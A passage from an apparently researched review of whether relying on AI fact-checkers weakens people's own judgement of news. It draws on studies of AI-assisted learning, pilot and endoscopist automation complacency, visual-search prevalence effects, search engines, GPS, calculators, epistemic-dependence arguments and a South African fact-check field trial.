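Across these studies, people who ask AI for answers tend to do worse later than people who ask for hints or explanations. In Liu and colleagues' replication, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may exist because those who asked for answers were already less able or less interested.

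A third group in the same experiment shows that this problem is real. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, while the control group solved 77%. The control group had no AI either, so avoiding it can't explain the difference. The people who ignored the assistant were probably more motivated or better at fractions to begin with. The pretest didn't reveal this because it was easy and all the groups had similar scores. Comparing people's test scores with their own pretest scores doesn't remove the problem either, because the non-users improved by 11 points and the control group by 1.

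The random assignment supports only the overall loss of 6 points. If the assistant harmed only the people who asked for answers, their average loss would have to be about 10 points, which is possible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

The same problem affects the other comparisons. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six patterns of use, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%, but each pattern contained two to seven people. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Strömberg and colleagues found that the exam losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who did their homework implausibly fast and got high marks for it. Those who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, but they may have been more conscientious.

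Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied what people said to an assistant. Participants solved an end-game puzzle in Connect Four (139 people) or Othello (111 people) while chatting with GPT-5.5, which would reveal the best next move on request. They then solved one or two similar puzzles alone. Thinking aloud in the chat correlated with better unaided play (0.36), and asking directly for the solution correlated with worse play (−0.22). Li and colleagues excluded people who called themselves skilled players, and describe the results as associations, not effects. The correlations may partly reflect differences in aptitude even among beginners, since someone who quickly grasps why a corner matters in Othello will have more thoughts to type and less need to ask for the move.

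Assigning people to different assistants gives better evidence, as Bastani and colleagues did with GPT Base and GPT Tutor. Their result is consistent with the idea that giving answers causes the harm. Fischer and colleagues' result suggests that simply making AI harder to reach isn't a reliable remedy.

### Failing to learn a skill and losing one

Suppose two people each identify 65% of fake headlines. The first could identify 80% before she began to rely on a chatbot. The second is a teenager who has always asked a chatbot and never got beyond 65%, while classmates who checked headlines themselves reached 80%. Only the first person has lost a skill, but a single test would show the same 15-point gap for both.

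Most of the harm in these studies came from people learning less, rather than losing skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin's programmers couldn't have lost their knowledge of Trio because they had never used it. The Turkish students took their exam minutes after practising, and the ones with GPT Base had learned less from the practice. Trattner points out that scoring lower than people who practised without AI doesn't show that someone got worse, since both groups may have learned something.

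The timing of the losses in China also fits this explanation. Scores in monthly exams, which cover recent lessons, fell within about six months, while the full loss in entrance exams, which cover several years of work, took about two years to appear. A student who took up AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the syllabus, so if AI had made students forget what they knew, entrance-exam scores should have dropped sooner.

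Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments are harder to classify. Most of the adults could already do fractions, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can't have made them forget how. The AI group may have tried less hard once the chatbot was removed. The control group was also better warmed up, having just worked through 11 or 12 problems alone and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Both would temporarily lower the AI group's performance relative to the control group's without any loss of skill.

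Evidence of deskilling has to come from people who had a skill before they had the tool, such as pilots or experienced doctors. An adult who has read newspapers for 30 years is more like these professionals than like the Turkish students. AI checkers may harm younger people more because they are still learning to judge news. Strömberg and colleagues found larger exam losses among students in lower secondary school than among older students, though they studied schoolwork rather than news.

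### How far this applies to judging news

Practising a maths problem teaches a method that works on other problems of the same type. A student who can find the slope of one line can find the slope of another. Every problem on the Turkish exam matched a practice problem, so skipping the practice directly hurt a student's results. News claims are less alike. Checking a photograph of a flood teaches little about checking a crime statistic, except for general habits such as looking up who published it. A person who lets an AI check the photograph may therefore miss less useful practice than a student who lets it solve a maths problem.

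Feedback matters even more. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who got a problem wrong saw the right solution. Wu and colleagues showed the correct order after every puzzle, and programmers often get an error message when their code is wrong. News readers seldom get such corrections unless a checker provides them, so the practice that an AI checker replaces may teach them less than practice in maths would. Relying on AI is therefore likely to weaken people's skills less when they check news, and could even improve them.

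Some findings suggest that the harm extends beyond rules and formulas. The reading experiment had no formula to learn, and its 13-point gap was larger than the one in the better fractions experiment. But the answers were in the passages, while a reader checking news often needs information from elsewhere. In China, losses were largest in social-science subjects, averaging 27%, compared with 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Exams in politics and geography partly test recall, which isn't the same as judging a claim, but people who know more about these subjects probably find it easier to notice when a news story doesn't make sense.

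Debugging was the skill that suffered most among people who had let an assistant write their code. This may be the most relevant programming result, because finding a mistake in code that looks right resembles finding an error in a confidently worded AI verdict.

Reduced effort seems the most likely effect to carry over to fact-checking, because it doesn't depend on learning a particular method. Someone who has just had a chatbot check five posts may not feel like opening three websites to check the sixth. Reduced effort would also fit Rani and colleagues' results, where the only clear decline came just after people had used the chatbot. Neither their study nor Liu and colleagues' experiments can show whether such declines add up over months of daily use.

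## Pilots and endoscopists after long use of automation

Pilots and experienced doctors who use automation could lose skills, but they may also do worse while it is running because they stop watching it.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on automation complacency. In a simplified flight simulator, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault, which participants had to spot themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

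After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for people whose system varied. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very well with either system. So those with the steady system had moved their attention to the jobs that seemed to need it, and hadn't lost any skill.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), reviewed later research and attributed both complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Seeing the machine fail seems to help. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites an experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than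 people who had only been told about them.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a post while half-watching television is also dividing their attention. They are worse off than the people at the simulator, because no gauge shows them when a verdict is wrong. They would have to look for errors themselves, so even a chatbot whose accuracy varies a lot may seem consistent.

### What pilots forget

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, set out the best-known argument about lost practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that people keep through practice, and automation removes most of that practice. Operators also take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than the everyday work did. Bainbridge added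 that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they learned from manual control, but later operators never learn those skills.

Much of this applies to fact-checking. Chatbots are most likely to fail on new or misleadingly worded claims, so people who have left the easy cases to them would have to judge the hard ones alone. According to slides from a NASA talk, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

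In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested the argument on 16 airline pilots. They graded the pilots' performance in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

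The practice that mattered most seems to have been what pilots did while the automation was on. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight did worse on the thinking tasks, so pilots who follow the flight mentally may keep the skill without flying by hand. The study can't establish this, because pilots whose minds wander may differ in other ways. It also tested each pilot only once and inferred the loss of skill from the fact that airline pilots once had to master these tasks.

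Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that airline pilots with less recent practice were also less accurate at hand-flying an approach. Still, checking a claim consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that Casner's pilots had trouble with. A reader has to decide what to look up next and notice when a source can't be trusted.

### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

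The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI used in colonoscopy marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates develop fewer cancers later.

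*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided examinations from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

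The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London offered another explanation, that the doctors may have been rushed or tired because the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. These figures may overstate the extra work because they cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so some of the additional examinations probably replaced screening.

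A change in the patients seems a more serious problem. Because screening was suspended, the centres took more people from the waiting list, who may have had fewer adenomas to find. The age adjustment used just two groups, patients under 60 and older patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

The examinations done *with* AI in the second period make it more plausible that the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials had suggested that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so with similar patients and unchanged skill the rate should have been in the mid-30s. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. But the same would happen if doctors had become less attentive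 whether or not they were using AI, so these results can't rule out deskilling.

The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change was not significant. The women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and it is hard to see why AI would affect them so much more. The centres that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this pattern across centres could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

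Even if AI did cause the fall, lost practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did only about a fifth fewer unaided diagnostic examinations than before, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Osmani suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also thought the doctors might have become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and another in which people found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected AI support.

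*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), proposed a less worrying interpretation called skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable AI might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This division of labour is sensible only while the AI is on. In a reply published with the letter, three of the study's researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

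### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rate the Norwegian registry uses as a stand-in for adenoma detection.

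*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese hospital that had put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Unaided detection did not decline over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving without it, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

| Study | Endoscopists | When they did the later unaided examinations | Unaided detection |
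|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | While using AI on other days | 28.4%, then 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | After AI was removed | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 inexperienced | After AI was removed | 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | 53 of mixed ability | While using AI in other rooms | No decline over three years |

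Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. This would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between AI and unaided work, and their unaided detection did not decline.

The Norwegian result also offers only limited reassurance about experienced doctors. Its interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so it nearly includes a loss as large as the Polish one. Those doctors didn't find more polyps with the AI than without it (26.7% compared with 28.3%), and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some disliked using it. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI would have little reason to get worse once it was removed. Because of the 5 mm threshold,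 the study would also miss any loss confined to very small growths.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve through experience, which could offset a loss caused by the AI. None of the three studies followed comparable endoscopists who never had AI, and the four-week chatbot study by Rani and colleagues also lacked a comparison group without AI.

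Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the Japanese data, examinations without AI had found significantly more invasive cancers than an equally large group with AI (31 compared with 16). They suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that cancers averaging 2 cm across are hard to miss with or without AI, so the groups had probably differed in some way nobody measured. That explanation seems likely. A similar problem would arise in fact-checking if a tool that checks names and figures led people to overlook misleading framing.

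### When fakes become rare

People can also miss a larger share of fakes simply because they see fewer of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among cluttered everyday objects, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

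Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a clinic where cancer was rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms as a separate set, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

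Most of the effect is a change in response bias (c). Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search*, found that as targets became rarer, sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, but people became more reluctant to report a target and stopped searching each picture sooner.

A filter that removed most fakes from a news feed could have the same effect. Take a reader with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts believing a fake and doubting a real story as equally bad. The best setting for that reader is

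c = ln(real items / fake items) / d′

With 500 real stories and 500 fakes, the best value of c, the reader's threshold for calling a story fake, is 0. If a filter removes 450 of the fakes, the best value rises to about 1.15, so the reader should require much stronger signs before calling anything fake.

| | Fakes seen | Fakes caught | Fakes believed | Real stories doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 421 (84%) | 79 | 79 |
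| Filter, reader as suspicious as before | 50 | 42 (84%) | 8 | 79 |
| Filter, reader adjusts | 50 | 22 (44%) | 28 | 8 |

The reader who adjusts catches barely half as large a share of the fakes as before, even though their skill hasn't changed. That reader also believes far fewer fakes in total than before the filter and hardly ever doubts a real story. Real readers probably adjust less and more slowly. But if researchers tested the adjusted reader on a set of items that was half fake, the result could easily look like deskilling unless they also reported accuracy on real items.

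Filters are also likely to remove the crudest fakes, which can lower even d′ without any change in the reader. Suppose half the fakes are crude and look 3 standard deviations faker than the average real story, while the other half are subtle and look only 1 standard deviation faker. A reader who labels a story fake when it looks more than 1 standard deviation faker than the average real one catches about 98% of the crude fakes and 50% of the subtle ones, or 74% overall. Once the crude fakes are gone, the same reader catches 50%, and measured d′ drops from about 1.6 to 1.0.

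The prevalence effect applies mainly to platforms that remove or hide posts, because a chatbot that answers only when asked doesn't remove posts from the feed. But chatbot users face a similar problem when they check the chatbot's own answers. If 19 verdicts in 20 are right, people will tend to miss the wrong one because it is rare, just as baggage screeners miss knives. Short periods of practice can reduce these misses. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) did this by giving people brief blocks in which targets were common and they learned whether each answer was right.

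### How news readers differ from pilots and doctors

Unlike pilots and endoscopists, most news readers have no professional skill to lose. Pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, and the Polish endoscopists had examined thousands of patients. Few readers have been trained to judge claims, and many never looked up sources anyway, so they lose little practice by using a chatbot. Deskilling is a more realistic risk for journalists, Community Notes volunteers and other people who check claims often.

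Readers also get less feedback than pilots. A pilot who drifts off course sees it on the instruments. An endoscopist gets a laboratory report on a growth sent for testing but doesn't learn about missed growths unless a cancer turns up years later. Readers, too, seldom learn that a news story they believed was false, so neither they nor endoscopists are likely to notice their skills getting worse. The Polish doctors' detection rate could be calculated from their records, but nobody keeps such records for readers.

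Frequent practice may partly protect readers' ability to detect deception. Someone who asks a chatbot about one post in fifty still judges the other 49 alone. But people rarely look up sources for posts that don't bother them, so asking the chatbot about that one post could replace most of their practice at searching.

News readers also have less at stake than pilots and doctors. A pilot's mistake can kill people and a doctor's can let a cancer grow, while someone who believes a false story about a politician usually suffers no consequences. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people rejected wrong AI advice about twice as often when they had money at stake and saw whether each answer was right. News readers normally have neither the money nor the feedback. Since complacency affects even experts whose mistakes can do serious harm, people checking the news in their spare time are probably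 at least as prone to it.

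## Search engines, satellite navigation and calculators

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news have used everyday tools that do mental work for them for years. Research on search engines, satellite navigation and calculators examines how these ordinary users, rather than pilots or doctors, change when a tool is always available. It is also relevant to whether losing a skill matters if the tool does the job better.

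### When people hand work to a tool

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives an influential account of when people hand mental work to a tool. People compare how well they think they would do with and without help, and take the help if it seems more efficient, but they can misjudge how well they would do in either case.

Gilbert and other researchers have measured how wrong, using a game in which players drag numbered circles across a screen and have to remember that a few of them go to a particular side. Players earn 10 points for each of these that they get right from memory, or a smaller number if they use reminders. The reminders are worth using only if they pay more than

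10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders)

A player who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should therefore use reminders when doing so earns more than 6 points and rely on memory when it earns less. Ngai and Gilbert note in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) that players in these studies consistently use reminders too often. Less confident players use more reminders, even when their confidence is unrelated to how good their memory is.

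People sometimes choose sensibly what to offload. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people who could save some word pairs on a computer saved the hardest ones. But confidence in their own memory doesn't fully explain how much people offload. In *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* (Grinschgl and colleagues), false feedback changed what people thought of their memory but not how much they offloaded.

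In Ngai and Gilbert's experiments, five practice rounds improved players' choices when they predicted their score each time and then saw the real one. Predicting without feedback didn't help. News readers rarely get this kind of feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about a post before forming a view finds out whether the post was true, but not whether they would have got it right alone. They could keep asking about posts they would have judged correctly themselves, or keep trusting their ability to spot fake photographs long after the fakes have become too good for them to detect.

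### Search engines, memory and confidence

The best-known study of search engines and memory is a 2011 paper in *Science* by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. People typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who expected the computer to keep the statements later remembered fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. In another experiment, people remembered where a statement was saved better than what it said. The British Psychological Society cautioned that the study hadn't involved the internet, and that a notebook or a friend might have had the same effect.

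The best-known failed replication concerns a different experiment in the same paper. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour of words. After hard questions they were slower on words such as "Google", supposedly because the questions had made them think of searching. In 2018, a large replication project found no such slowing. Sparrow objected that the project had shown each word too often and used computer terms that had become outdated since the original experiment in 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, revised the design to meet these objections and still didn't find the effect. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took 821 milliseconds on internet words and 825 on other words.

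The memory result has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced it in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, but only when a practice round had shown people that the computer reliably kept what they saved. People seem to stop memorising information when they trust the computer to keep it, much as operators stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons and found a moderate average effect. This average means little because the effects range from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations and the comparisons mix memory, self-esteem and brain measurements. The studies also include one on taking exams on screen and one on smartphone memory training.

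Saving information on a computer can also help people learn something new. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes two experiments by Storm and Stone, with 20 and 48 students. The students studied ten nouns in one file and then ten more in a second. They remembered more of the second list if they had saved the first file than if they had closed it without saving. The benefit disappeared when they thought the saved file might not be there later.

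This benefit doesn't always appear. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven experiments with 892 students, in which taking a screenshot of an artwork clearly worsened memory for it and brought no consistent gain elsewhere. Most of these students weren't trying to memorise anything, so they may have had little effort to redirect. Similarly, letting a chatbot check a claim might free someone to think about what follows from it, but only if they would otherwise have worked at checking it.

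Searching also makes people overestimate what they know. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments in *Searching for Explanations* (2015). Half the participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and the rest read the same explanations without searching. The searchers then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics without help. Eliseev and Marsh replicated this in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023) and found that seeing a list of search results before reading raised confidence as much as searching did.

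Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found a similar error when people predicted how they would do unaided. After ten general-knowledge questions, people who had used Google expected to do better on a second test without it than people who had answered from memory. According to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, the effect disappeared when Google's results were delayed by 25 seconds, perhaps because the wait gave people time to notice that they didn't know the answer. Grok's public replies typically take about a minute, which might reduce this overconfidence in its users. A private chatbot usually starts answering within seconds, and a string of good answers could easily leave its users thinking they have become good judges of news.

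People who have just searched also seem more likely to search again. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment in which people answered hard trivia questions either with Google or from memory, then answered easier ones with the option of using Google. Of those who had used Google for the hard questions, 30% never tried to answer an easy one from memory. This doesn't fit well with Risko and Gilbert's account, because people who feel more knowledgeable after searching should feel less need to search. Habit may outweigh how knowledgeable people feel. This result is more worrying for fact-checking, since many of those people could probably have answered the easy questions without Google.

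### Years of satellite navigation and calculators

When the review with Gilbert came out, Risko said in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* that there had been little research on the long-term effects of such devices. The best evidence since then on satellite navigation comes from *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), which tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal in virtual mazes with no navigation aid. In one maze, drivers learned which of 12 paths held an object, then saw the paths in new pairs. Someone who had learned where the right path lay among the mountains and pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned "go left at the pyramids" would go wrong. Drivers who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory.

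Thirteen of the 50 participants came back for retesting about three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. Feeling that they had a poor sense of direction did not explain why some people used GPS more, which Dahmani and Bohbot take as a sign that GPS caused the decline.

They may be right, but with only 13 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to pass the usual significance threshold, so any result that passes probably exaggerates the true effect. The two mazes also produced 11 different scores, and one of them could have correlated with GPS use by chance. No one assigned the drivers to use GPS, so a driver who lost interest in finding the way would have used it more and got worse at the mazes, even if GPS did no harm.

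In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found small negative correlations between GPS use and both knowledge of one's surroundings (−0.18) and sense of direction (−0.25). The correlation between GPS use and finding a route was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. They rated 69% of the studies they reviewed at moderate or high risk of bias.

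The two kinds of study in their review also gave different results. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew their surroundings less well. Six experiments compared people using GPS with people who had a map, directions or no aid. GPS users learned less about the area in two experiments and more in two others, and the remaining two found no difference. These experiments test how well people learn one place rather than the effects of years of use, but they still weaken the case that GPS explains the survey results. *How is GPS used* reports that people who depend on GPS also tend to be more anxious about navigating and to explore less, and either trait could explain both their reliance and their poor results. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no link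 between GPS reliance and navigation performance.

The evidence on calculators is older and more reassuring. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils could improve them. In fourth grade, however, at age nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found mixed results when pupils took tests without calculators, but no sign that calculators had hindered them.

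Many of these studies compared classes with and without calculators, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than the GPS surveys. But the pupils were still having ordinary maths lessons, while chatbot users get no regular practice at checking news by hand. A calculator also leaves the user to decide which sum to do, and it almost never gets the sum wrong.

### Surveys linking AI use to weaker critical thinking

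Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society*, one of two 2025 papers that drew wide attention for linking AI to weaker critical thinking, surveyed 666 people in the UK. Heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking and reported more cognitive offloading. Age could explain some of the link, because younger participants used AI more and scored lower than older ones. Education could also explain some of it, and AI may attract people who dislike effortful thinking. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations, even with a statistical model that places offloading between AI use and critical thinking, because the causal order is an assumption built into the model.

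Lee and colleagues, in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. As Trattner points out, such reports describe people's experiences and don't show that they lost skill. Less effort isn't always bad either, since a routine email may not need much thought.

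The studies of older tools can't show that long use causes a loss of skill either. The search-engine experiments randomly assigned people, but their use lasted only minutes. The Montreal study covered years but wasn't randomised. The randomised studies of AI and learning come closer to showing this, though most tested people soon after they had used the AI.

### Whether losing the skill would matter

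One could argue that even if years of AI checking weaken people's own judgement, the loss hardly matters because they always carry a better checker with them.

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives this reply solid support. People can check only a small part of what they believe. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for every part of it. Each was still right to accept the result, because each had good reason to think that the others had good reasons. By the same argument, someone who insists on judging everything alone will often be less rational than someone who defers to a person better placed to know.

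In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. In later work on extended knowledge, Duncan Pritchard and others have argued that beliefs reached through a tool can count as the user's own knowledge if the tool is reliable and properly integrated into the user's thinking. On this view, a good AI checker becomes part of a person's ability to judge news, so relying on it doesn't mean that the person has lost that ability.

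A simple calculation can also support this side. Suppose a reader judges 70% of claims correctly alone, the AI gets 95% right, and relying on it lowers the reader's own accuracy to 60%. If the reader uses the AI for nine claims in ten and always accepts its verdict, they will be right 91.5% of the time. That is more than 20 points better than before they used the AI, and one point below the 92.5% they would reach with their old skill intact.

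For someone who asks about only one claim in 50, the result is very different. With the same 10-point drop, that reader would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 70% before the AI came along. If s is the share of claims that the reader takes to the AI, p the AI's accuracy, u the reader's original accuracy and d the drop in it, the reader comes out ahead only when

s × (p − u) > (1 − s) × d

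With these figures, s has to be above about 29%, and probably few people ask a chatbot about that many of the claims they meet. Admittedly, such light use seems unlikely to cause a 10-point drop. But the argument works best for people who consult the tool as constantly as Otto consults his notebook.

More accurate AI directly fixes only one of the situations where people still need their own judgement, the one where the AI is wrong. Even then, having kept the skill may not protect people much, because Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed wrong answers to puzzles that many of them could have solved.

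An AI fact-checker's accuracy doesn't help when nothing prompts the reader to consult it. Suppose a reader becomes suspicious of 40% of the false posts they see and asks an AI that exposes 90% of those. The reader then rejects 36% of the false posts. A perfect AI would raise that to 40%, but if the reader had meanwhile come to suspect only 35% of false posts, they would reject only 35%, fewer than with the old AI.

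Suspicion depends partly on remembered facts. Anyone who knows that Norway has fewer than six million people will doubt a post saying that eight million Norwegians signed a petition, while someone who relies on a search engine for such facts may scroll past it. A tool that checked every post without being asked would largely solve this problem, but that requires a different design rather than a more accurate AI.

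An accurate AI fact-checker also doesn't help people when they aren't using it. A caller pretending to be from the bank presses for an immediate answer, and people at a family dinner usually believe or dismiss a rumour before anyone reaches for a phone.

*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* found that people rarely noticed when researchers tampered with information they had saved outside their own memory, and that they often came to remember the inserted items as part of the original. A company or government that controls a chatbot's instructions could tamper with its verdicts in a similar way. A more capable AI might be better at ignoring false web pages planted by outsiders, but its owner could still change its instructions. A long record of accurate verdicts could even make manipulation easier, because users would have little reason to be suspicious when the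 answers on one subject changed.

Users also have to decide whether to trust the AI. Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert is rational only for someone with good reason to think that the expert knows. By that standard, asking the AI whether it is reliable doesn't give users good reason to trust it. As AI gets more accurate, users who trust it blindly will be right more often, but they won't have any better grounds for their trust.

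People who rely on chatbots could also rely on organisations that test them, roughly as most people do with medicines. But the testers need people who can tell true claims from false ones without the AI they are testing. Most readers could probably lose some of this skill without disaster as long as fact-checkers and researchers keep it, but those two groups are also the most likely to use AI checkers all day.

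## Regular fact-checks in South Africa and lessons on health claims in Uganda

A few large field trials have tested whether outside help can make people better at judging claims they haven't seen before. In South Africa, people received professional fact-checks for half a year. In Uganda, children received lessons and their parents received a podcast, both on how to judge claims about medical treatments.

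### Six months of fact-checks by WhatsApp

In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, which sent participants three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, or about 39 in all. Most dealt with false stories about politics or health then spreading on South African social media. The researchers enrolled 8,947 adults through Facebook adverts, and 4,543 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, including a control group that received no fact-checks.

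The fact-checks came in four formats. One was a text message with a one-sentence summary of each fact-check and a link to the full article. The other three were versions of a podcast in which two presenters explained how they had checked each claim: a long version of six to eight minutes, a shorter one, and a long one with added remarks about how fear and worry for relatives can lead people to be fooled. Most recipients could earn money by doing well in a monthly quiz on the fact-checks. The other recipients and the control group were given quizzes about popular culture instead.

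In the final survey, participants rated two true and two false stories that Africa Check had not covered. Discernment was 0.06 standard deviations higher among people who had received fact-checks and the matching quizzes than in the control group. That gain would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Belief in four conspiracy theories, which Africa Check also hadn't covered, fell by 0.11 standard deviations.

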